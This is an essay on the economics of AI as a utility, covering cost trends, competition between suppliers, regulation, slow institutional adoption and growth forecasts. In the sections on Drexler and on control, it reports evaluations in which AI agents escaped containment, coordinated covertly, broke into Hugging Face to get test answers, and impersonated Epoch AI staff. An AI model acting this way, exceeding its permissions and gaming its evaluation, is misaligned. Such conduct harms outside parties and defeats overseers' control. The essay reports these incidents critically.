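The AI pioneer John McCarthy proposed a computing utility in a lecture at MIT in 1961, when a computer filled a room and few people could use one directly. Fano (1964) reports in *The MAC System* that McCarthy imagined it supplying computer power to each customer "where, when, and in the amount needed". Fano compared the computers of the time to early steam engines, which were far stronger than any person or animal but couldn't help individuals with their daily work until electricity carried the power to them.

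Fano's group at MIT had built a small version. From November 1963, people could dial into a shared computer from teletypes, and each user had an allotment of minutes. By the following year, up to 24 people could use it at once. In a demonstration in June 1964, Fano spent about an hour at a terminal writing, correcting and running a program that found prime numbers, and used 1.3 minutes of the computer's time.

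He thought the comparison with electricity left out the more important benefits. A computing utility would also offer programs and data, store each customer's private files, and let designers work together on one project. Power companies store nothing for their customers, which is one reason they can leave easily.

Companies sold shared computer time to banks and other large organisations for about two decades, until minicomputers became cheap enough for most firms to own. Shared computing returned in the 2000s as cloud computing. Metered AI services may also lose customers if the equipment to run AI becomes cheap enough to own.

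McCarthy's utility would have supplied computing power for programs that people wrote, but today's AI companies propose to supply the thinking as well. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports a talk in March 2026 in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that intelligence would be a utility like electricity or water, and that "people buy it from us on a meter". He also wanted it to be "too cheap to meter", a phrase from the energy industry that he admitted hadn't quite worked out. The words "from us" matter more than the meter, because a world in which everyone buys from OpenAI would meet some of the five conditions but leave customers with no other supplier.

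### Services without a general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest argument that very capable AI could take the form of a range of products. Drexler started from the tasks people want done and described advanced AI as a collection of services that perform them, whereas earlier writers had usually imagined a superintelligence as a single agent pursuing its own goals.

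Using translation as his main example, he argues that great knowledge doesn't by itself give a system long-term plans. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, because people write about all of these. But the task is bounded, since it ends once the text is translated. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will spend its computing power applying that knowledge to the translation.

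A collection of AI services becomes general by including a service that develops new ones. When a client needs a service that doesn't exist yet, some AI systems interpret the request and ask for clarification, and others propose a design, build it and test it. The collection can then provide almost any ability on demand, though no single system in it has every ability.

Drexler thinks an agent that rewrites itself would add little to this. Any technique that let an agent improve itself would be a technique for AI research, and developers could use it directly without building the agent. Keeping development separate from use also has practical advantages. A translation service doesn't need to carry the tools for building AI, and developers can test a stable product before they release it.

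Progress could still be fast. Drexler considers automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, but the feedback loop would run through a whole industry's tools and laboratories and need not happen inside one machine.

An obvious objection is that people want agents. Someone moving house would rather have one system handle the whole move than use separate services to compare vans, draft letters and change the electricity contract. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems limited to giving answers would lose out commercially to ones that act, because acting is more useful and waiting for a person is slow.

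The market has borne him out. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) attributes part of a large shift in market share between AI companies to the rise of coding agents. This is consistent with Drexler's view, since he said AI services could include agents as long as each had a bounded task. Most of today's agents fit that description. A customer gives one a job, it works for minutes or hours, and it stops. The developer improves the underlying model separately and releases a new version. But Drexler expected many focused systems, and one general model now does most of these jobs.

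His argument has held up less well on safety, because a system given a bounded task can still act outside it. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes an OpenAI test from July of that year in which a model with deliberately weakened safeguards had to complete an evaluation. The model got past its containment controls, reached the internet and broke into the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face to obtain the answers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a similar episode from October, when agents in an outside company's evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. These were tests, and ordinary products have stronger safeguards, but an evaluation is about as bounded as a task can be.

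### How cheap could cognitive work become?

Genewein and colleagues expect falling costs to lead to "cognitive industrialization". Machines made standard goods cheap in the nineteenth century, and AI would do the same for standard mental work. Suppliers would become interchangeable, and firms could build whole industries on the assumption that such work is always available.

They estimate that even if investment stops growing, better chips and more efficient software will cut the cost of a fixed job about 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3), which they round down to four. The table applies this rate to a job that costs $1 billion today and adds a 13-fold yearly fall for comparison.

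| Years from now | Cost if it falls 4-fold a year | Cost if it falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $62.5 million | $5.9 million |
| 6 | $244,000 | $207 |
| 8 | $15,300 | $1.23 |
| 10 | $954 | less than a cent |

The 13-fold rate comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes a study by Epoch AI. The study tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, AI is getting cheaper 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century before 1973, so its price falls as far in about 22 months as electricity's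 did in those 100 years.

The 13-fold rate is an average and a poor basis for a ten-year projection. When an ability is new, its price falls about 75-fold a year, perhaps because the first supplier can briefly charge a premium. Two years later the price is falling 4.7-fold a year, close to the cautious figure that Genewein and colleagues use, and the decline may keep slowing.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. To separate better software from price competition, they looked at open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights. Anyone can run these models, so sellers can't charge much more than the cost of the computing. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. On the science test,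 the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. If the $1 billion job got cheaper at that slowest rate, it would still cost about $5 million after ten years.

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors cover AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy. This is probably true, but it can't explain much of the fall. A price that falls 13-fold a year drops about 2,200-fold in three years. If companies had charged full cost at the start and only a tenth of it at the end, the underlying cost would still have fallen about sixfold a year.

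Another reader objected, more convincingly, that a benchmark score isn't a finished piece of work. Someone has to check the output, repeat failed attempts and take responsibility for the result. If a report costs $10 in AI and $40 in human review, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI cuts the total from $50 to $40.77, a saving of 18%. Until people can trust the output without checking it, the cost of useful work will fall far more slowly than the price of AI.

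### Can customers switch suppliers?

A kilowatt-hour is the same from any power station, but a token isn't a standard unit, because models differ in ability and in how many tokens they use on the same job. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a reasoning model can cost less per token but more overall, since it writes much more before it answers. Customers therefore need to compare the price of completed jobs, which is hard to know in advance.

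Many customers can and do switch AI providers. Ramzanali and Rajan cite figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, on what businesses pay to build products on AI models. OpenAI had half of this market at the end of 2023 and 27% two years later, behind Anthropic's 40% and ahead of Google's 21%.

Suppliers can also refuse to sell. Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding agent, relied heavily on Anthropic's models. After reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access, and Anthropic's executives said they didn't want to help their main competitor. Anthropic also had its own coding agent, Claude Code. Electricity companies rarely compete with the businesses they supply, but AI companies often do, so a start-up may depend on its strongest rival for the models it uses.

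Agents may make switching providers harder. Translating a single document is already close to a commodity service, but an assistant that has worked in an office for a year has accumulated notes, files, permissions and habits that a new one would lack. These resemble the stored files and shared projects that Fano considered more important than raw computing power.

### Do fixed costs favour a few owners?

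Training a leading model costs a great deal no matter how many people use it, so a supplier with more customers has a lower average cost. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion developing a model, and each job then costs 10 cents to run. The company that sells 100 billion jobs has an average cost of 20 cents, and the one that sells 10 billion has an average cost of $1.10. The first can drive the second out of business by charging less. Some legal scholars therefore think AI models could be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower cost than several.

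That argument depends on running costs being low. If each job cost $5 to run, the average costs would be $5.10 and $6.00, and the smaller company might survive by being slightly better at something. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that new, harder tasks often need long outputs, and a supplier can't spread this cost over more users as it can with training. Long-running agents may therefore weaken the case for a natural monopoly by making each job more expensive to run.

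A model's lead also doesn't last. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading systems. On the science test that Gundlach and colleagues used, most of the best-value models at low and middle prices were open, and closed models led only at the highest prices. If this continues, people could own models about as capable as last year's best, much as firms once bought minicomputers and stopped renting time on a shared computer. Few households, by contrast, can generate all their own electricity more cheaply than they can buy it.

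Ramzanali and Rajan worry about a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another dominates for a few months after a major release. They think this might be worse than an ordinary monopoly, because small advantages in a fast-moving technology can compound. Changes in market share suggest that leads haven't compounded so far. But Ramzanali and Rajan add that one company might stay ahead if models became better than people at improving models. The utility account is therefore least likely to hold if there is an intelligence explosion.

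The competitors are also less independent than they look. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all four also supply chips or cloud computing. A customer who switches models may still be paying the same data-centre owner. Companies with such market power can also gain political power from it.

### When last year's model isn't good enough

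The price of a fixed ability fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models rose three- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and wrote more before answering. A buyer content with today's ability might pay a fifth as much next year, while one who always wants the best might pay three times as much. About half of the apparent progress on the science test was associated with higher spending.

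For many purposes the older model will do. A household that can already translate a letter or check a tax form well enough gains little from a better system. But when people compete, the value of a model depends on what the opponent has. A bank that defends its network with last year's model may face an attacker who has this year's, and a lawyer's AI needs to be better than the other side's. A fall in price can then lead both sides to buy more without either gaining. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for such contests, and mention that cheaper AI could lead attackers and defenders in cybersecurity to use dramatically more of it.

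The share of the economy that consists of contests is therefore an important unknown. Lawsuits, financial trading and cybersecurity are clearly contests. Advertising and product design partly are, since firms in those fields also compete for customers. If most valuable work is like this, AI could split into a cheap utility for ordinary tasks and an expensive market for the newest models, and most of the money would be in the market for the newest models. Electricity never split this way because no firm can buy better current than its rivals.

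### Chips and power

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for chips still exceeded supply, although the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Anthropic alone was spending on computing at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. As Gizmodo explains it, Altman's point about the meter was that companies will have to charge more or turn customers away if computing runs short.

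Prices can fall during a shortage because each job needs less computing every year. If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, and software improvements cut the computing needed for a given job to a third each year, the number of today's jobs that suppliers could do would grow nearly 14-fold a year. Ordinary users would benefit less if companies kept much of the new capacity for their own research.

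Electricity supply is harder to expand. OpenAI (2025) told the US government that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States had added only 51, and asked for 100 gigawatts a year. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making the gap sound alarming, but local opposition is also an obstacle. Ramzanali testified that more than 100 municipalities and the state of New York had halted the construction of data centres.

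He also thinks companies are building far too much, and compares the boom to the telecommunications bubble that burst in the early 2000s. A crash could leave cheap computing behind, as the telecommunications crash left cheap fibre-optic cable. The benefit wouldn't last as long, though, because cable stays useful for decades and AI chips are outdated within a few years.

AI is easier to distribute than electricity in one respect. Power companies have to generate current at almost the moment someone uses it, and they lose some of it over long distances. A data centre can serve users on another continent, or run long jobs at night, when power is cheaper. Ramzanali notes that fibre reaches only 60% of American homes, but text needs so little bandwidth that a slower connection is enough for most uses.

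### What would utility regulation require?

American regulators give most electricity companies a regional monopoly, since a second set of wires would be wasteful. In exchange, the company has to serve everyone in its area and let a state commission control its prices. American Economic Liberties Project's *The Just and Reasonable Utility Prices for Consumers and Businesses Act*, a piece of model legislation about electricity, explains the principle that rates must be "just and reasonable", which means enough to recover the costs that the company actually and prudently incurred. In simplified form, the calculation is:

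allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × value of assets)

An AI company might own $100 billion of data centres that lose $20 billion of value each year, and spend another $15 billion a year on power and staff. If the commission allows an 8% return on the data centres, the company may collect $43 billion a year from its customers.

This method suits an industry whose costs change slowly. A commission can spend most of a year on one decision, by which time the market price of the same AI ability might have fallen 13-fold. The commission would also have to decide whether a failed training run was a prudent expense. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company earning a regulated return on its assets has a reason to build more than it needs. Price controls make little sense for abilities that several suppliers already sell at falling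 prices, though they might be justified if one company had a lasting lead.

Access rules are more practical. Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule that would bar companies that sell access to their models from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in price, speed or quality. The rule would also cover how a company treats its own products and businesses it has invested in. Their proposal includes draft legislation for Congress, and Ramzanali recommended the same principle to the Senate in July 2026.

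In his testimony, he traces it back to the telegraph. In 1846, Samuel Morse's company promised in its rules to serve customers in the order they came, whatever their sex, wealth or station. Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879 by adding the words "or telephone". In 1968, federal regulators ruled that AT&T could not keep other companies' equipment off its network, which helped make way for the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem. The last case is the most relevant, because AT&T, like today's AI companies, controlled a service that other firms needed to compete with it.

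A neutrality rule would probably have protected Windsurf, but the rule would be hard to apply. Anthropic could have argued that a firm about to join its main rival was not similar to its other customers. And if a company short of chips slows down service for its customers at busy times but keeps its own coding agent fast, a regulator would need detailed records to prove it.

OpenAI has promoted one part of the utility model, universal access. Its policy chief argued for a "Right to AI" in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025) and described AI as a basic building block akin to electricity. OpenAI made a similar case in the policy paper it announced in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, the paper asks governments to treat access to language models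 as they treated access to electricity and the internet, and even to subsidise it. The article's objection is that the public would be paying for OpenAI's expansion. A subsidy that people could spend with any supplier, or use to run an open model, would meet much of that objection.

No regulator could make AI suppliers as indifferent to their customers' purposes as power companies are. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a supplier may refuse to serve terrorists and criminals and may slow down spammers. But a refusal on safety grounds can look just like one that protects the supplier's own business. For example, a coding agent that finds security flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, and may also compete with one of the supplier's own products. A workable law would need someone outside the company to review such refusals quickly enough for a start-up to survive the wait.

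## Would institutions absorb human-level AI slowly?

No matter how cheap AI becomes, it changes little until firms, hospitals and courts put it to work, and so far they have been slow to do so. Hundreds of millions of people use it, yet its measured effect on economic output is still small. Institutions might not stay slow after human-level AI. Even if they did, very gradual adoption might transform the economy within a decade if the possible gains doubled every year.

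### Four stages with separate speeds

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions will absorb AI slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades even if its abilities advance quickly.

They divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Second, companies build products with it. Third, early users learn what the products are good for. Finally, firms, professions and laws adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates the middle stages with an AI code editor and people who use it to make simple apps.

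A laboratory can release a new model every few months, but turning it into a dependable product takes longer. People change their habits slowly, though fairly predictably. Institutions adapt last, and may hardly change at all, because many parties often have to agree. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious cost.

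They also argue that earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of most work. The parts that are still slow are often held up by regulation or some other outside constraint. In competitive fields such as law, much of the gain may go into an arms race. If both sides' lawyers can write twice as many motions, the case may take as long as before.

The risk of deadly mistakes further limits AI in high-stakes uses. A sepsis-prediction tool from the medical software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital. Most American doctors now use AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. The share who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all encourage doctors to keep making the decisions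 themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control for a related reason. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* distinguishes capability, the ability to solve a given task, from power, the ability to change the world. An AI system's power depends on what people let it do. A system might know enough to replace a medical researcher, but it couldn't do the whole job unless society let it run large experiments on people. They expect businesses to want oversight because unsupervised mistakes are expensive, and they want regulators to require it where necessary. In the guide they write that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

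This is the weakest part of their case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared store of software and used it to exchange 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents took part in the intrusion. This happened in a test with weakened safeguards, so it is poor evidence about ordinary products, but it shows that a capable system can sometimes take power that nobody meant to give it.

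### What "normal" does and doesn't mean

Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that "normal" doesn't mean mild or predictable. AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect more surprises. They also don't treat a disappointing model as support for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it, since they expect slow effects in either case.

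This makes the view hard to test by watching AI's abilities, but a large jump in ability that led to a large jump in output within two or three years, across many industries, would prove them wrong. They accept that their whole thesis might fail, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The acceleration at Anthropic should therefore make them somewhat less confident, although it concerns how fast a company builds models, not how fast others adopt them.

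They don't try to predict what comes after the world their essay describes, which they say would be like predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Their account therefore applies much better to the first years after human-level AI than to a world with ASI.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies the assumption that each advance in AI may have to wait until people have widely deployed the last one. If so, slow adoption would slow the technology too. This may be true of skills that AI can learn only on the job, such as managing a difficult client, but not of mathematics and programming, where models have improved very quickly by practising on problems that a computer can check.

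In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on reform. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI is absorbed. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but think these need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose. The three are founding a research organisation to study what limits wider use of AI.

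### Why electric factories took forty years

The usual precedent is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David used its history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why a better machine can take decades to raise productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The shafts lost power over distance, so owners packed the machines close together in buildings several storeys high and arranged the machines by how much power they needed. When electricity came, many owners saved a little on fuel by replacing the steam engine with a big electric motor, but they kept the shafts and belts.

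The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Without heavy shafts overhead, they could use lighter, single-story buildings with room for cranes. But this required a new factory and new ways of running it, and owners had little reason to scrap a steam plant that still worked well.

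Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the rise to the spread of electric motors.

A firm that adds a chatbot to an otherwise unchanged procedure is a bit like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. But in some ways AI should spread faster than electricity did. Most offices can use it through the computers and cables they already have, without rebuilding. AI can also advise a firm on how to reorganize, which an electric motor couldn't do.

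### Access, regular use and changed output

Access to AI has spread fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this mostly reflected curiosity, and that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million. They also object to counting people as users of a feature just because they have access to it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, less than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day.

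That example also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. In August 2025 OpenAI began switching users to a reasoning model automatically when a question seemed to need one. Within days, Sam Altman reported that the share of free users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7%. These users didn't have to spend years learning a new habit because the product now selected the model for them.

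Regular use at work is much lower than access suggests. In 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to Narayanan's slides. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all.

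Output has changed least. More than 80% of the firms in that survey reported that AI had affected neither their productivity nor their employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

Most of these figures come from before agents could do a day's work unaided, so they don't show how fast the newest systems will spread. They also don't show whether adoption is slow because of institutions or because the products aren't good enough yet. Imas and colleagues report evidence for the second explanation. On tests written by experts in banking, consulting, law and medicine, models scored 67% on one-step tasks but only 24% on tasks with many steps. If unreliability is the main barrier, better models will remove much of it, but legal barriers such as licensing laws won't change just because models improve.

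### The coordination threshold

Imas and colleagues think AI's effects have been small partly because agents still work together badly. Their model separates competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which determines how productivity changes as a group grows.

In their example, a product requires both coding and writing. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. The model combines the two skills with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that is pulled towards the lower score, so each person working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both would have a competence of 3, which is higher than any of these people alone but lower than the team.

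The number of members matters too. Output per member in the example is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where L is competence, m is the number of members and c is their average coordination. The exponential term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which are large at first and then level off. The last term represents the cost of working together, which keeps growing with the size of the group as long as c is below 1. Output per member therefore peaks when m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

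| Coordination (c) | Best size of firm | Output per member at that size, if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| above 1 | no limit | keeps rising with size |

More skilful agents raise L, which increases the output of a firm of any size but doesn't change the best size. Better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile. Once c passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per member, and in a big enough market one giant AI firm can undercut all the others. An economy just short of that point could reorganise after an improvement too small to show up on any benchmark, while one far from it could absorb very large gains in skill with much less reorganisation.

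Current agents seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord that imply doubling a team of agents raises its output by only 39% to 60%, though the estimates ignore the value of finishing sooner. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. But the agents that organised the intrusion into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do, coordinated rather well.

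Crossing the threshold would change the size of firms more suddenly than the amount they produce. At a coordination of 1.01, a firm of a million agents makes about 22% more per member than the best firm at 0.99. A cost advantage of that size could win a market, but it wouldn't transform living standards. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is somewhat "ad hoc". Their model compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it can show which firms win but not whether winning takes two years or thirty. It is therefore compatible with slow absorption.

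### Would a twenty-year lag slow things down?

Cunningham thinks slow adoption would matter surprisingly little. He imagines that potential output, what the economy could produce if it used AI fully, doubles every year, while actual output closes only about 3.4% of the gap each year. At that rate, half of the gap would remain after 20 years if potential output stood still, which he considers a very conservative reading of the historical evidence.

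The table shows the result, with output at the start set to 1. The last column shows the same calculation with adoption about ten times slower.

| Years | Potential output | Actual output, closing 3.4% of the gap a year | Actual output, closing 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 18 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 68 | 7.1 |

For two years the economy looks fairly ordinary. By the fifth, 3.4% of the gap is as large as the whole original economy, and from then on actual output comes close to doubling every year. It ends up about four years behind potential. (These figures measure each gap at the end of the year. If firms close it continuously, output after five years is 2.3 times its starting level instead of 2.9.)

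Electrification suggests that closing 3.4% of the gap a year is too fast for the early years. At that rate, a 20-year half-life, electric motors would have supplied about 45% of factory power by 1899, but their true share was below 5%. A rate of 0.3% fits that record better. But when potential doubles every year, making adoption ten times slower delays the take-off by only about three years, so the exact speed of adoption is not a good objection to Cunningham.

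His other two premises are much more doubtful. If potential output grew by 10% a year instead of doubling, actual output would be only about 6% higher after five years. Annual doubling needs something like AGI in his strict sense, including robots that can do any physical job. It also needs enough energy and materials to keep those robots working. He accepts that land, energy and minerals would eventually limit growth.

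The calculation also assumes that adoption speeds up in proportion to the gap. In the fifth year, people would have to reorganise enough work to add an entire economy's output. The evidence on past lags comes from technologies that improved far more slowly, so we can't use it to predict how firms would behave when the target doubles every year. If institutions could never manage more than 5% growth a year, output would be 28% higher after five years, however large its potential became.

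Cunningham expects the incentives to overwhelm such limits. He argues that regulations would have to tighten each year to hold output down, and that the rewards for evading them, or even for seceding, would become "incredibly strong". This is convincing for a software company that can move abroad, but less so for a planning office or a court, which won't decide thirty times as many cases just because the potential gains are thirty times as large. Adoption would probably speed up as the gap grew, but by less than his calculation requires.

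### Can AI get round slow institutions?

AI could do much of the work of adoption itself. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help build tools that advise farmers on pesticides. AI as capable as those engineers could work with thousands of firms at once, connecting their old databases, rewriting their procedures and training their staff. Cunningham's 3.4% would then be too low. Genewein and colleagues expect any task that still needs people to become a bottleneck, which would increase the pressure to automate it.

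This reply works best for building products and teaching people to use them. It works less well for the final stage, reform, because someone with authority has to agree to it. An AI could draft a new liability law in an afternoon, but a legislature would still have to pass it, and the people who benefit from the old law would oppose it.

Adoption is also much easier when AI replaces a worker than when it assists one. A translator who uses AI has to learn a new way of working, while a publisher who replaces the translator with AI only has to change supplier. This may be why Imas and colleagues find the clearest disruption on online freelance platforms, where buyers have no department to reorganise. After generative AI arrived, the number of jobs and earnings on these platforms fell, and the remaining jobs tended to be more complex.

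Whole firms could be replaced in a similar way. Imas and colleagues give two examples. In one, AI gradually becomes more skilful inside a firm of people and machines, and the firm sheds its human specialists a few at a time. In the other, AI agents get better at coordinating until AI-only firms can produce more cheaply than firms of people. The human firms then close, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. This happens when coordination reaches about 0.85, well below the threshold of 1, so competition from cheaper AI firms can cause a sudden change even without a giant AI firm.

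Electrification also went fastest in new and growing industries, where owners were building factories anyway. Imas and colleagues cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than similar young firms and have fewer layers of management. So far these are small companies with human founders, not firms run by AI.

New firms can't avoid every institutional delay. An AI-run bookkeeping service might win clients within months, but a new hospital needs licences, buildings, insurers and the trust of its patients. Health care alone makes up more than a sixth of the American economy. AI agents would also need rules about who can sign a contract and who pays when something goes wrong. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat it as an open question which institutions markets of AI agents would need.

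Governments could remove some of these obstacles deliberately. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a debate in May 2025 between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the United States and China each fear falling behind the other, so they set up special economic zones where many ordinary rules don't apply. Lifland expected rivalry and profit to overcome many of the barriers Kapoor considered durable. Such zones could help with factories and power stations, which need land and permits, but would do little for teaching or nursing, which have to take place where people live.

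### Slowing down on purpose

Institutions may also absorb AI slowly because people want them to. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reported that the industry lost nearly all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*, opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Restrictions on data centres could slow AI even though few of these opponents were voting on superintelligence.

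Restrictions on data centres might slow growth more than rules about how people use AI. In Cunningham's calculation, halving the rate at which actual output catches up with potential output delays the economy by about one year. If having fewer chips to run AI on means that potential output doubles only every two years, actual output after ten years is about four times its starting level instead of 68 times. The restrictions would have this effect only if they reduced the total number of data centres. If one town refuses a data centre, the developer may just build it in the next county or in another country.

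Campaigners have also asked for a general pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the leading companies carried on. *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, likens this plan to the calls for a pause in early 2023. Its writer thinks superintelligence could arrive fairly soon, but he is inclined to dismiss the whole scenario because he finds its economics absurd.

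Competition makes it hard to pause, even if pausing would be wise. Companies that wait may lose customers, and governments may fear falling behind militarily. Narayanan and Kapoor think the military fear is exaggerated, because knowledge of how to build AI spreads between countries within months and no country keeps a lead for long. They expect the country that uses AI best to gain more than the one that invents it. That weakens the case for racing to build the most capable model but gives governments another reason to adopt AI quickly.

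Rich societies can refuse a useful technology for a long time. The European Union has allowed its farmers to grow almost no genetically modified crops. But those crops would have added little to its income. If Cunningham's numbers were right, after five years a country that kept AI out would produce about a third as much as a neighbour that adopted it. Few governments could justify that to their voters, so a long delay would probably require the leading powers to act together.

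An agreement to limit computing power would be easier to check than one to limit the use of AI, because a large data centre is hard to hide and can draw as much electricity as a city. It would be harder to count the offices that have handed a task to an AI system. But the limit on computing power would have to keep falling as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, a fixed stock of chips could do 27 times as much work after three years.

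## How fast could science, industry and the economy grow?

Growth could become far faster than any country has managed, but only if AI and robots took over nearly all research and production. If even a tenth of that work still depended on people or slow experiments, that tenth would hold back the rest. Forecasts range from a fraction of a percentage point of extra growth a year to a century of technical progress in a decade, and much of the gap comes from how much work each forecaster expects people to keep doing.

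### A century of progress in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. Astronauts would reach the Moon less than four years after the first non-stop flight across the Pacific. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the launch of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People would still think at their usual speed, so governments would have a tenth of the time for each decision.

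MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to match the research-related thinking that AI systems do. They estimate that the computing power for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of that computing power supports about ten times as much work as a year earlier. AI research effort therefore grows 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by 4%. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, total research effort grows at nearly AI's rate. AI will probably reach that level later than median-level AGI. Forethought uses the term AGI only for systems that outperform at least 90% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

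The tenfold figure may be too high, because it is based partly on falling prices, which also reflect cheaper chips and competition. Gundlach and colleagues attributed only about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms. But 2.5 times 3 is still 7.5-fold growth a year, faster than the fivefold in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case. In that scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, and research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches people. Their aggressive case keeps the 25-fold rate, which comes to about a hundred-trillion-fold over a decade.

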